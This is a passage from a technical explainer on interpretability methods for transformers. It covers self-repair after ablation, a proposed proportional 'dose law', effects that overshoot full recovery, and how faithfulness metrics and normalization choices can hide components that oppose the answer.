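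The size of this effect depends on the kind of ablation. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributes most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they set it to zero. For another head in the last layer, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

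Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They clipped the share repaired on each token to between 0% and 100%, because the unclipped averages were too extreme to interpret. They warn that the result is only a rough indication. Clipping records any repair larger than the head's entire direct effect as 100%, so the estimate could partly mean that normalization repairs more than the full effect on 30% of tokens.

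#### Repair by a few neurons

Rushing and Nanda also traced repair in the final MLP layer to individual neurons. When they ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to the repair was usually one that had lowered the correct word's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. Component D in the invented example follows the same pattern.

A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, yet the top one alone compensated for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8 in over 40% of cases. However, different neurons compensate on different prompts. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the neurons in a layer also changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out.

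Rushing and Nanda concluded from this variety that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation". They speculate that if the residual stream works as a draft prediction and each layer corrects its remaining errors, a later head may do work that an ablated head has left undone. But they note that some heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous word, do not seem to benefit from self-repair.

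### The dose law

More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation, which is that later components respond in fixed proportion to the signal they receive from an earlier one. On this view, an ablation changes the signal and the response changes in proportion, without any component switching on to repair damage.

To test the idea, they weakened the signal in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict, measured as the logits of words for the correct verdict minus those for the wrong one.

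#### Ablations as doses

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The dose, λ, places any replacement value on a scale set by these two numbers. Keeping the activation at 5 is a dose of +1, replacing it with the partner's value of 1 is a dose of −1, and the midpoint, 3, is a dose of 0. In general,

**λ = 2(m − v)/Δ**

where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own.

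Every standard ablation corresponds to a dose on this scale, but the experimenter usually does not choose the dose. For a pair with activations of 5 and 1, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond the partner's value. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 3.4, mean ablation is a dose of +0.2. For a pair with activations of 3.2 and 2.8, the same two ablations are doses of −15 and +2. A dose of +2 strengthens the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the average dose from mean ablation was close to 0, but doses on individual pairs reached a magnitude of 5.1.

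#### Counterweights and relays

At each dose, the researchers measured how much various later directions contributed to the verdict. A direction here is a single neuron, or another fixed pattern that an attention head or MLP layer can add to the residual stream. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much the correct verdict lost. This loss is the direction's contribution, E. It is positive if the direction supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. They propose that

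**E(λ) = own + γλ**

The constant, own, is the contribution at dose 0, when the core no longer distinguishes true from false. The slope, γ, measures how the contribution changes with the core's signal. As the signal weakens, a direction with a positive γ (a relay) contributes less, and one with a negative γ (a counterweight) contributes more. In the invented example, D has an own value of 0 and a γ of −0.8 if we count only what it writes.

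The fitted values for four real neurons show how different two counterweights can be:

| Neuron (layer, then number) | own | γ | Clean, λ = +1 | Neutral, λ = 0 | Partner's value, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27.13033, counterweight | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Gemma 38.7088, counterweight | −0.20 | −0.65 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Mistral 24.4907, counterweight | +0.10 | −0.09 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
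| Qwen 27.15192, relay | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

The first two neurons oppose the verdict in the clean model and oppose it less when the core's signal weakens, like D. The third contributes almost nothing in the clean model and more as the signal disappears, like B. In Ahmad and colleagues' equation, the third neuron's clean score of zero is a balance between support from elsewhere and opposition to the core, but a backup that came into use gradually would give the same three numbers. A counterweight is therefore not always an opposing component, and a negative γ alone does not distinguish release from recruitment.

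#### How well the law fits

Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 as following the law, but the inclusion test was only for a nonzero slope, not for a straight-line response.

A separate test supports a roughly straight-line response. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at +½ and −½, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements more accurately, so the responses do bend slightly. Even so, the results fit a smooth, nearly proportional response much better than a component that suddenly switches on.

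The slopes are also partly related to the model's weights. Directions whose input weights more closely matched what the core writes tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The weights did not predict the slope's sign, and the match correlated about as strongly with the direction's clean effect as with its slope.

Ahmad and colleagues then tested GPT-2 small on 300 pairs of IOI prompts, with Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten other heads in the published circuit come late enough to react. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They were five Backup Name Movers, the negative head 10.7 and the third Name Mover, 10.0, which supports the correct name in the clean run. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

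#### Limits of the law

The straight-line relation holds only for doses between −1 and +1, roughly the range of activations that the paired statements produce. Most responses level off beyond this range, and many ordinary ablations fall outside it. On IOI, mean ablation put head 9.6 outside the range for 40% of prompt pairs and head 9.9 outside it for 8%.

The evidence covers one true-or-false task and IOI. In the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights strongly raise or lower words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about components in general. They also acknowledge that their results do not rule out a backup in the strictest sense, meaning a component that has no connection to the core's signal in the clean model and switches on only after an ablation.

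### One mechanism or several

The two accounts are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that lower the correct word's score, and lower it less after an ablation, as counterweights should. Differences in the size of the change made to a head's output could also explain some of the variation between tokens. When a researcher replaces that output with the head's output on random text, each draw changes it by a different amount, and a component that is sensitive to the amount will respond differently each time.

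However, nobody has shown that doses explain most of this variation. Calculating a dose requires a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and the ordinary text in Rushing and Nanda's experiment doesn't have one.

Normalization is a separate mechanism. In the three large models where Ahmad and colleagues checked it, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the strongest counterweights. It also cannot make an opposing contribution supportive, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. But their experiment replaced one active value with another, which does not shrink the residual stream the way removing a component does. They accept that normalization matters for ordinary ablations and recommend controlling for it there. The dose law may therefore describe the way many later components react, but it does not account for all self-repair.

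### What a single ablation shows

A heatmap of single-component ablations would look different under each kind of compensation. If later components that normally oppose the ablated component do so less after the ablation, its score is smaller than its direct effect. The opposing components have negative scores, so a colour scale that distinguishes negative from positive values will show them. If a backup component takes over instead, the main component again looks weak, but the backup scores zero. No colour scale can reveal the backup, because an irrelevant head also scores zero.

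If Rushing and Nanda are right, many heads in later layers should look weaker than they are, by amounts that vary with the prompt and the type of ablation. They argue that this is often tolerable when the aim is only to find the main components, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after later components partly compensate. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified.

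The dose law predicts that a component's score depends on the dose its ablation applies. In the first invented network, a dose of 0 removes A's contribution and D's response, which lowers the logit difference by 1.2. A dose of −1 reverses both and lowers it by 2.4. A dose above +1 would raise the logit difference and give A a negative score. Two heatmaps of the same model could therefore disagree because their ablations used different doses. The law also implies that a later component's score in the intact model depends only on the sum of own and γ, so a score of zero may be the sum of two larger numbers that cancel.

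#### Joint ablations

Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can be identical in every individual measurement of them in the intact model, including the effect of ablating each one. Telling them apart requires removing the main component as well. Ranking heads by their single-ablation effects identified the eight IOI backups with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their effect grew after the Name Movers were removed scored 0.94.

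Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 joint ablations. Starting from a known set of important heads takes far fewer, because each remaining head needs only one more ablation with that set removed. The set should be as complete as possible. In Gemma, Ahmad and colleagues swapped the two core neurons at a dose of −3, well outside the range where the law holds. Swapping either neuron alone made 3 of 12 opposing directions support the verdict, and swapping both made 10 support it.

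#### Sweeping the dose

A joint ablation cannot show whether a backup comes into use gradually or all at once. In the second invented network, B writes nothing at a dose of +1 and 0.8 at a dose of 0. These measurements fit both a backup that responds in proportion to the lost signal and one that switches on only when the signal is gone. At a dose of +½, the proportional backup would write 0.4 and the other would write nothing.

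Head 11.10 in GPT-2 small shows why the two methods sometimes need to be combined. When Ahmad and colleagues swept the dose of the two Name Movers, 11.10's contribution first fell and then rose, which does not fit the law. They repeated the sweep with head 10.7 added to the core, so that 10.7 could no longer react freely. 11.10's response became nearly linear, and its slope changed from −0.07 to −0.27. Both are negative heads, and in the first sweep 10.7's reaction had hidden most of 11.10's.

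## What an effect above full recovery means

Overshoot is an effect above 1. Under denoising, it means the patched model favours the correct answer more strongly than the clean model does. Opposing components can cause overshoot in a single patch, or in a whole circuit when researchers ablate everything outside it. A single patch can also overshoot because later components use the clean activation differently in a corrupted context, or because researchers trained the patch to have a large effect.

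### Opposition that stays corrupted

In the invented five-component network, patching A, B and C together gives a normalized effect of 1.30. A single patch can have the same effect if it replaces a state that A, B and C all read but D does not. D then keeps its corrupted activation, whereas its clean activation would lower the logit difference by 1.2 more. The effect exceeds 1 because the patch restores all the components that raise the logit difference but not the one that lowers it.

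Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured how much larger a patch's effect becomes when the layers that oppose it are held fixed. Their prompts list example sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for one class and "bar" for the other, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. They scored each prompt by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one. In Qwen3-4B, two attention heads write the class of the new sentence. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt whose last sentence belonged to the other class lowered the margin by 0.53. When Gao and Gao repeated the patch with the late MLP layers fixed at their original values, the margin fell by 0.66, about 25% more, because those layers could no longer counteract the change.

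In SmolLM3-3B, a patch had a larger effect than the prompt change it came from. Gao and Gao changed one example sentence to the other class, which lowered the margin by 2.05 with rare words as labels and by 1.30 with labels like "foo". They then restored the original prompt and patched in only the outputs of 20 heads that read the labels. The margin fell by 2.16 and 1.52, so the effects are 1.05 and 1.17 on a scale where 1 is the full drop from changing the sentence. Opposing components that kept their original activations would explain the excess, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. With 71 prompts for each kind of label, the 5% excess could also be chance.

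### A clean activation in a corrupted context

Suppose the clean state at one word would add 2.0 to the logit difference if a later head gave that word all its attention. In the clean run, the head gives the word half its attention, so the word adds 1.0. In the corrupted run, the head gives it 0.9 of its attention, because other words determine the head's attention pattern, but the corrupted state adds nothing. Patching in the clean state now adds 1.8. If nothing else differs between the runs, the normalized effect is 1.8 even though no component opposes the answer, because the head gives the clean state more weight in the patched run than in the clean run.

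Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found a clear case of overshoot in Pythia-410m. Their clean and corrupted prompts were short film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. Patching the whole state at those two words restored 120% of the clean effect at layer 14 and 122% at layer 15, with confidence intervals entirely above 100%. The six other models they tested in this experiment did not overshoot. The result could come from opposition, a change in how later heads used the two words, or both.

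If the two prompts have the same length, patching every position in a layer must give an effect of exactly 1, because everything after that layer then receives the same input as in the clean run. Patching whole states can therefore give an effect above 1 only when part of the layer stays corrupted. If patching a full layer gives any effect other than 1, that indicates an error in the code.

### A patch trained to have a large effect

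Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction in the residual stream and patches only the state's component along it. Researchers usually train the direction to make the clean answer as likely as possible. In published results, patching along such a direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state, so the direction seems to isolate the relevant information more cleanly.

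A two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz shows why this does not follow. Suppose that the clean prompt changes the state by (1, 0), and that the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the state by about (0.854, 0.354), which changes the output by 1.207. The effect exceeds 1 because this patch also moves the second coordinate, which the clean prompt does not change. Patching the remaining, perpendicular part moves that coordinate back and changes the output by −0.207. The negative effect results from how the patch divides the state, not from an opposing mechanism in the network.

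How far a learned direction can overshoot depends on the angle θ between the change in the state and the direction that the output depends on. If all prompts share that output direction, and the output responds roughly linearly, then

**largest possible effect / effect of patching the whole state = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)**

An angle of 45° gives 1.21, as in the example. In real models, the median angle just before the output was 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers, which gives about 3.3. At that angle, almost all of the change in the state is perpendicular to the direction that affects the answer, so a learned direction that combines the two can produce a much larger effect.

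Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on up to 90 tasks in 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, where patching the whole state gives an effect of exactly 1, DAS scored reliably above 1 in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model. They then started from the same directions and changed only the training objective. When they trained toward the effect of the whole input instead of rewarding ever larger effects, the learned direction's effect ended a median of 3% from that target. This is strong evidence that most of the excess comes from the objective.

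Inside the network, an inflated effect can look like ordinary partial recovery. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole layer 10 state at the verb of a film review had an effect of 0.09, while patching only the learned direction had an effect of 0.86. Both are below 1, so a reader could not detect the inflation from the normalized scale alone. Across six smaller models, DAS had a reliably larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region that the change in input could affect.

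Much of this excess comes from changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention patterns, the total excess fell by 58%, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect. A learned direction can make later heads attend to a word they would otherwise give little weight, so it can change the output at a site where the network itself passes on almost no information about the answer.

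Another possible explanation is that the whole state contains a second feature that opposes the answer, and that DAS leaves it out. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on subject-verb agreement. Their original prompt pairs differed in both the subject noun and its number. When they made new pairs that differed only in number, DAS overshot by about as much as before, so a counteracting effect of the noun does not explain the excess, at least on this task.

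A published score above 100% may also be too uncertain to need an explanation. An earlier study reported that a learned sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b recovered 109.8% of the clean effect when patched at every position in a layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and obtained 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%. They recommend comparing a learned effect with whole-state patching at the same site. Any excess does mean that the output moves further, but it measures what the chosen intervention can make the network do rather than what the network normally does at that site.

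### Why circuits score above 100%

Researchers test a proposed circuit by keeping its components and ablating everything else. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains. It can exceed 100% if the circuit supports the correct answer and the ablation removes components that oppose that answer. In the invented network, keeping only A, B and C gives a faithfulness of 130%. The IOI circuit without its two negative heads reaches 114% of the full model's logit difference.

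When effects add, faithfulness equals 1 minus the sum of the omitted effects. In the invented network, A and C scored 0.90 because the omitted effects of B and D nearly cancelled. If A's effect were 0.80 and D's were −0.40, the omitted effects would cancel exactly, and A and C alone would score 1.00.

A score of 100% is not evidence that a circuit is complete. A score of 130% is in one way more informative, because it shows that the ablation changed something important outside the circuit. The ablation may have removed components that work against the behavior, but researchers need to check whether the score stays above 100% with a different kind of ablation before concluding this.

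### The ablation method can change the result

Wang and colleagues originally measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness at 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways and got very different results.

Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages. Miller and colleagues also ablated edges, the connections that carry one component's output to one later component, so they could cut a connection between two heads and leave other connections from the same heads intact. The median score was well above 100% when they ablated edges at the token positions specified by the circuit. They considered this method the closest match to the original hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections.

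Ablating at every token position also consistently lowered the score. Replacing activations with values from individual prompts instead of averages lowered it too, though the difference was statistically significant only for ablations of whole heads. The order of the two names in the first clause also affected the score.

The average also hid large differences between prompts. On some, the circuit's logit difference was far above the full model's, while on others it had the wrong sign. The most extreme scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues warned that a circuit's average faithfulness may be good partly because scores far above 100% offset scores below 0%. They recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

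They also used small transformers built to run known programs to show that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation. One program required each token's position. Setting activations to zero destroyed this information, so the connection carrying it had to be in the circuit. Replacing activations with those from another prompt preserved it, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection could be left out.

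### CPR and CMD

Later work made these choices more consistent. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), specifies which altered prompt supplies the replacement activations for each test prompt. It also separates the search for components that improve performance on a task from the search for every component with a strong effect, including those that harm performance. Earlier studies had often mixed these two aims.

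Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit as

**f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))**

where m is the logit difference and the empty circuit has every component ablated. They measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot it against size. They then calculate two scores from such curves:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
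- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at f = 1, and 0 is best.

Consider an invented method that finds circuits with the following faithfulness:

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area missing below 1 is 0.05 and the excess area above 1 is 0.24. CPR adds the excess, giving 1 − 0.05 + 0.24 = 1.19. CMD counts both as errors, giving 0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29. Now suppose a second method also reaches 1.0 at a share of 0.1 but stays there, matching the model. Its CPR is 0.95 and its CMD is 0.05. The method that overshoots therefore has the better CPR but the worse CMD.

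On a single curve, CPR cannot exceed 1 + CMD. Yet on IOI in Gemma-2 2B, Mueller and colleagues report a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for the same method, a fast approximation to patching edges. This is possible because they build different circuits for the two scores. They add the edges with the highest signed scores first for CPR, so harmful edges enter last, but for CMD they add the edges with the largest effects in either direction. A CPR of 3.20 means that the circuits' average faithfulness across sizes was more than three times the full model's. The CMD of 0.04 shows that including strong effects of both signs brought the circuits close to the full model's behaviour.

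*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark, keeps both scores. It recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including undesirable behaviour.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying strongly harmful components. Their large absolute scores put them into the circuit, which lowers faithfulness and makes CMD worse. The objection is strongest for small circuits, where a strong opposing head may enter before most of the components it normally counteracts. In a larger circuit that contains both, including the opposing head should bring the behaviour closer to the full model's and so improve CMD.

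### A circuit that beats the full model

Gao and Gao's circuit for in-context learning (learning a task from examples in the prompt) recovers well above 100% of the effect. It contains reader heads, which find examples of the same class as the new sentence and copy their labels, and opposing heads, which the researchers call brakes. The brakes lower the score of the most recently seen label, which keeps the model from favouring it. Ablating 24 brakes in Qwen3-4B raised the margin by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads.

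To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept its heads and replaced the outputs of all other heads with values from matched prompts. They did this only at the last position, where the model gives its answer, and the late MLP layers ran normally. A first version with 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin. They then added 110 readers and brakes they had found while studying labels with ordinary meanings, for a total of 189 of the model's 1,152 heads.

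The 189 heads did better than the intact model. With labels like "foo", the margin rose by 0.89 above its intact value of about 0.55, and with rare words it rose by 1.26 above about 1.14. Keeping no heads lowered the two margins by 0.69 and 0.95 from their intact values, so the circuit's faithfulness on the benchmark's scale is roughly 2.3 in both cases. The circuits for SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B also outperformed the intact models, although Llama's gain with labels like "foo" was only 0.03.

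Gao and Gao had already found with the 79-head version that ablating the remaining late heads helped, and concluded that those heads act on balance as brakes. Results from the larger circuit fit this explanation. Ablating the heads it leaves out raised the margin in each of the two later groups of layers and lowered it slightly in the early layers. The circuit already contains many brakes, so the overshoot indicates that heads outside it also lower the margin substantially.

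The researchers nevertheless call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. Their test supports the narrower claim that the named heads are sufficient at the last position when the rest of the prompt runs normally. It does not show that these heads account for the model's actual margin, because the unnamed heads reduce that margin by about a nat (the unit of a natural logarithm). The size of the overshoot also depends on the replacement values. An early version of the experiment mixed prompts with different pairs of labels, which moved some results by up to a nat in either direction.

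### A cap at one

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, also test the effect of removing a circuit while leaving everything else in place. They patch the circuit's heads with activations from an altered prompt, then divide the resulting damage by the damage from patching all the candidate heads. They call this ratio *kill*. A value of 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing all the candidate heads.

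In the invented five-component network, corrupting A, B and C but leaving D intact lowers the logit difference from 3 to −2.2, a drop of 5.2. Corrupting everything lowers it only to −1, a drop of 4. The kill score is 5.2 / 4 = 1.30. Corrupting the circuit does more damage than corrupting all the components because D, when left intact, still lowers the logit difference.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate *net*, a measure of how specific a circuit is to one task, by capping this value at 1 and subtracting the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks. They explain that a circuit should not score higher because removing it does more damage than removing every candidate would. Without the cap, very large damage to the target task could also hide damage to other tasks.

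Capping kill scores at 1.00 is sensible for ranking circuits, but it discards evidence that some heads work against the answer. A score of 1.30 suggests that the heads left in place do this, but capping makes it identical to a score of 1.00, which gives no such sign. When removing the circuit improves performance on another task, the researchers also count the damage to that task as zero, so that the improvement cannot offset harm to other tasks. This hides heads that support the answer on the target task and oppose it elsewhere.

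Their summary score, the circuit recognition score, averages a curve over circuit sizes, giving more weight to small circuits. It again applies a cap, treating every value above 1 as 1, so the two invented faithfulness curves would receive the same score. The capped score neither rewards overshoot, as CPR does, nor penalizes it, as CMD does.

The change in weighting can matter as much as the cap. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One rises early, while the other stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The overshooting curve has a higher CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD (0.05 against 0.06). The new score is higher for the early curve (0.76 against 0.59) because it gives small circuits more weight.

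Compensation is a separate problem, which the researchers address while searching for circuits. They test sets of heads together, so that a main component and its backup can fall into the same set. They can also hold some later components, called witnesses, at their original values so that these cannot react. On IOI, the Backup Name Movers had a larger effect (0.74) than the main Name Movers (0.14) when tested in the usual way. With witnesses, the main Name Movers had the larger effect (1.16, against 0.60 for the backups).

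Holding components fixed did not help consistently across models. Holding all eligible components fixed lowered every summary score in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task but reduced faithfulness and kill. Starting with large sets of heads and gradually moving to smaller ones gave more consistent gains.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparison of their method with Matryoshka Attribution shows how much the treatment of overshoot can affect a ranking. On 12 task-model combinations from the benchmark, Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR for faithfulness, but most of its lead came from the area above 1. Its average CMD was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their method.

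### When overshoot is acceptable

Whether overshoot counts against a circuit depends on what researchers claim for it. If they only want to know which components support an answer, they have good reason to leave out components that oppose it. The circuit containing Gao and Gao's readers outperforms the model, but that doesn't make the readers any less real. A researcher who wants to strengthen a behaviour may even prefer the circuit with the highest CPR.

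If a circuit is meant to explain how the model produces its answer, an effect above full recovery means the explanation has failed. A circuit with a faithfulness of 2.3 produces a much stronger preference for the answer than the full model does. Something outside the circuit must account for the difference, and it may be as important as the named components. It may also contribute to the model's errors, since it can outweigh the support for the correct answer when that support is weak.

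Researchers who report a supporting circuit can show how much opposition it leaves out by adding the strongest known opposing components and measuring faithfulness again. In the original invented network, adding D lowers the score for A, B and C from 1.30 to 1.00, which accounts for the whole excess. In the modified network, adding D lowers the score for A and C from a seemingly perfect 1.00 to 0.60, which reveals the missing support from B.

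## Choosing the metric, the normalization and the average

Researchers turn the logits from patched runs into one score per component by choosing a metric, usually dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and averaging over prompts. Any of these steps can turn an effect below 0 or above 1 into an ordinary-looking number before anyone plots it.

### The range of each metric

The invented five-component network has a clean logit difference of 3 and a corrupted one of −1. Suppose that the task is IOI and that "Mary" and "John" share all the probability. A logit difference of d then gives "Mary" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 0.95 in the clean run and 0.27 in the corrupted run. The normalized effect of each patch depends on the metric:

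| Patch | Logit difference | Probability | Log probability | KL recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0 |
| D | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.78 | −0.87 | 0 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| A, B and C together | 1.30 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1 |

Accuracy is 1 if "Mary" has the higher logit and 0 otherwise. KL recovery measures how much closer the patch brings the model's predictions to those of the clean run:

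**KL recovery = 1 − KL(clean, patched) / KL(clean, corrupted)**

#### Probability and log probability

A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so if its value is p in the corrupted run, a patch can lower it by at most p and raise it by at most 1 − p. If the clean probability is q, the normalized effect must therefore lie between −p/(q − p) and (1 − p)/(q − p). In the example these limits are −0.39 and 1.07. The joint patch of A, B and C scores 1.30 on logit difference, but it could not score above 1.07 on probability, however strongly it favoured "Mary".

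Researchers usually want a clean prompt that the model answers confidently and a corruption that removes the answer completely. Both choices push the upper limit on normalized probability towards 1 and the lower limit towards 0, so a well-designed experiment leaves the least room for negative and above-full effects. If the corrupted logit difference were −4, for example, the lower limit would be about −0.02. D would still lower the logit difference by 1.2, a normalized effect of −0.17, but its normalized effect on probability would be −0.01.

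Log probability has no lower limit, so D stands out more clearly in that column. But log probability cannot exceed 0, so once the correct answer is the model's top guess, it barely rises even if the model becomes much more confident. Heimersheim and Nanda call this saturation.

#### KL divergence

KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when two distributions are identical, so KL recovery cannot exceed 1. An overshoot moves the predictions away from the clean run again and appears as a shortfall. The joint patch overshoots, taking the logit difference to 4.2, and has a KL recovery of 0.98. A patch that took the logit difference only to 2.12, a normalized effect of 0.78, would have the same KL recovery, so a reader who sees only that value cannot tell whether the patch overshot or fell short.

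Negative effects remain visible in a denoising experiment, where KL recovery has no lower limit. They disappear in a noising or ablation experiment, which starts from the clean run, where the divergence is 0 and can only increase. Ablating D makes "Mary" more likely and ablating B makes "Mary" less likely, but both increase the KL divergence and so look like damage.

Treating both kinds of deviation alike is useful for checking whether a circuit behaves like the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that KL divergence has been proposed as a remedy for circuits that look complete only because they omit opposing components. KL divergence also responds to changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task.

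#### Accuracy

Accuracy reflects an effect only if the effect changes which answer comes first. In the table, C helps, D opposes and E does nothing, but all three score 0 on accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda add that accuracy can attribute the whole effect to one of many contributors because that one happened to push the answer over the threshold.

If the corrupted run gets every prompt wrong, accuracy cannot show a negative effect. Poonia and Jain (2025) used two metrics in this situation in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*. They asked Llama 3.2 1B multiple-choice questions while telling it to answer as, for example, a "good student" or an "Asian student". They kept the questions that the model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with another, then patched activations from the correct run into the incorrect one.

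Their first metric was whether the correct option had the highest logit of the four after patching. This metric could only stay at 0 or rise. Their second was the change in the correct option's logit minus the average change over all four options, which could be positive or negative. When they patched single heads, eight had a strong positive effect on the second metric and four had a strong negative one.

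#### Logit difference

Logit difference has no limit in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda also consider it closer to how a transformer works, since each component adds to the residual stream and so changes the logit difference. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The logit difference can mislead because it also rises when a patch merely damages the wrong answer. In the invented network, a patch that erased every preference between the names would take the logit difference from −1 to 0 and score 0.25. On the TransformerLens prompts, the same failure would score 0.5. The metric can also hide a negative effect. If D lowered the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 1.2 each, the difference would not change and D would score 0.

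The answer's probability usually reveals this kind of damage. A real model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so a damaged model spreads its probability over many other words and "Mary" gains little. The table cannot show this because it allows only two possible answers.

#### A less obvious upper limit

*Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies why language models make mistakes when closing parentheses, measures a circuit's faithfulness as the correct token's logit divided by the largest logit. This ratio is at most 1 whenever the largest logit is positive. The full model gets every test prompt right, so its own ratio is already 1. A circuit can therefore match the full model on this measure but never exceed it, even if it omits every component that opposes the answer.

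### How probability missed a negative head

The lower limit on probability has affected published experiments. When Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI with swapped names, logit difference and KL divergence detected both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, but probability detected only 10.7.

In the corrupted run, the average probability of the correct name was 0.03, so no head could have an effect below −0.03. The average effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, which put the detection line, two standard deviations below the average, at −0.027. To cross it, a head had to cut the probability of the correct name from about 0.03 to about 0.003, a reduction of 90%. Head 11.10 removed nearly three quarters of the remaining probability, but its effect of −0.022 was too small to be detected.

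A weaker corruption leaves the probability more room to fall. When Zhang and Nanda used Gaussian noise, the corrupted probability of the original answer was 0.13, and the probability metric detected both negative heads. When they used a stronger corruption, replacing all the names with three unrelated ones, that probability was only 0.0005. The probability metric then detected neither head, but logit difference still detected both.

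When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the two names in the first clause, logit difference again detected both negative heads, but probability detected neither, whether they used new names or noise. KL divergence also missed both heads, although it has no lower limit under denoising. They do not explain this result, but it shows that a metric without a limit can still miss an effect.

Patching in the other direction should leave more room for probability to change. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 0.48 on clean IOI prompts, so noising a negative head could raise that average by as much as 0.52, though Zhang and Nanda did not test this. The possible increase is smaller when a model is already almost certain of the answer.

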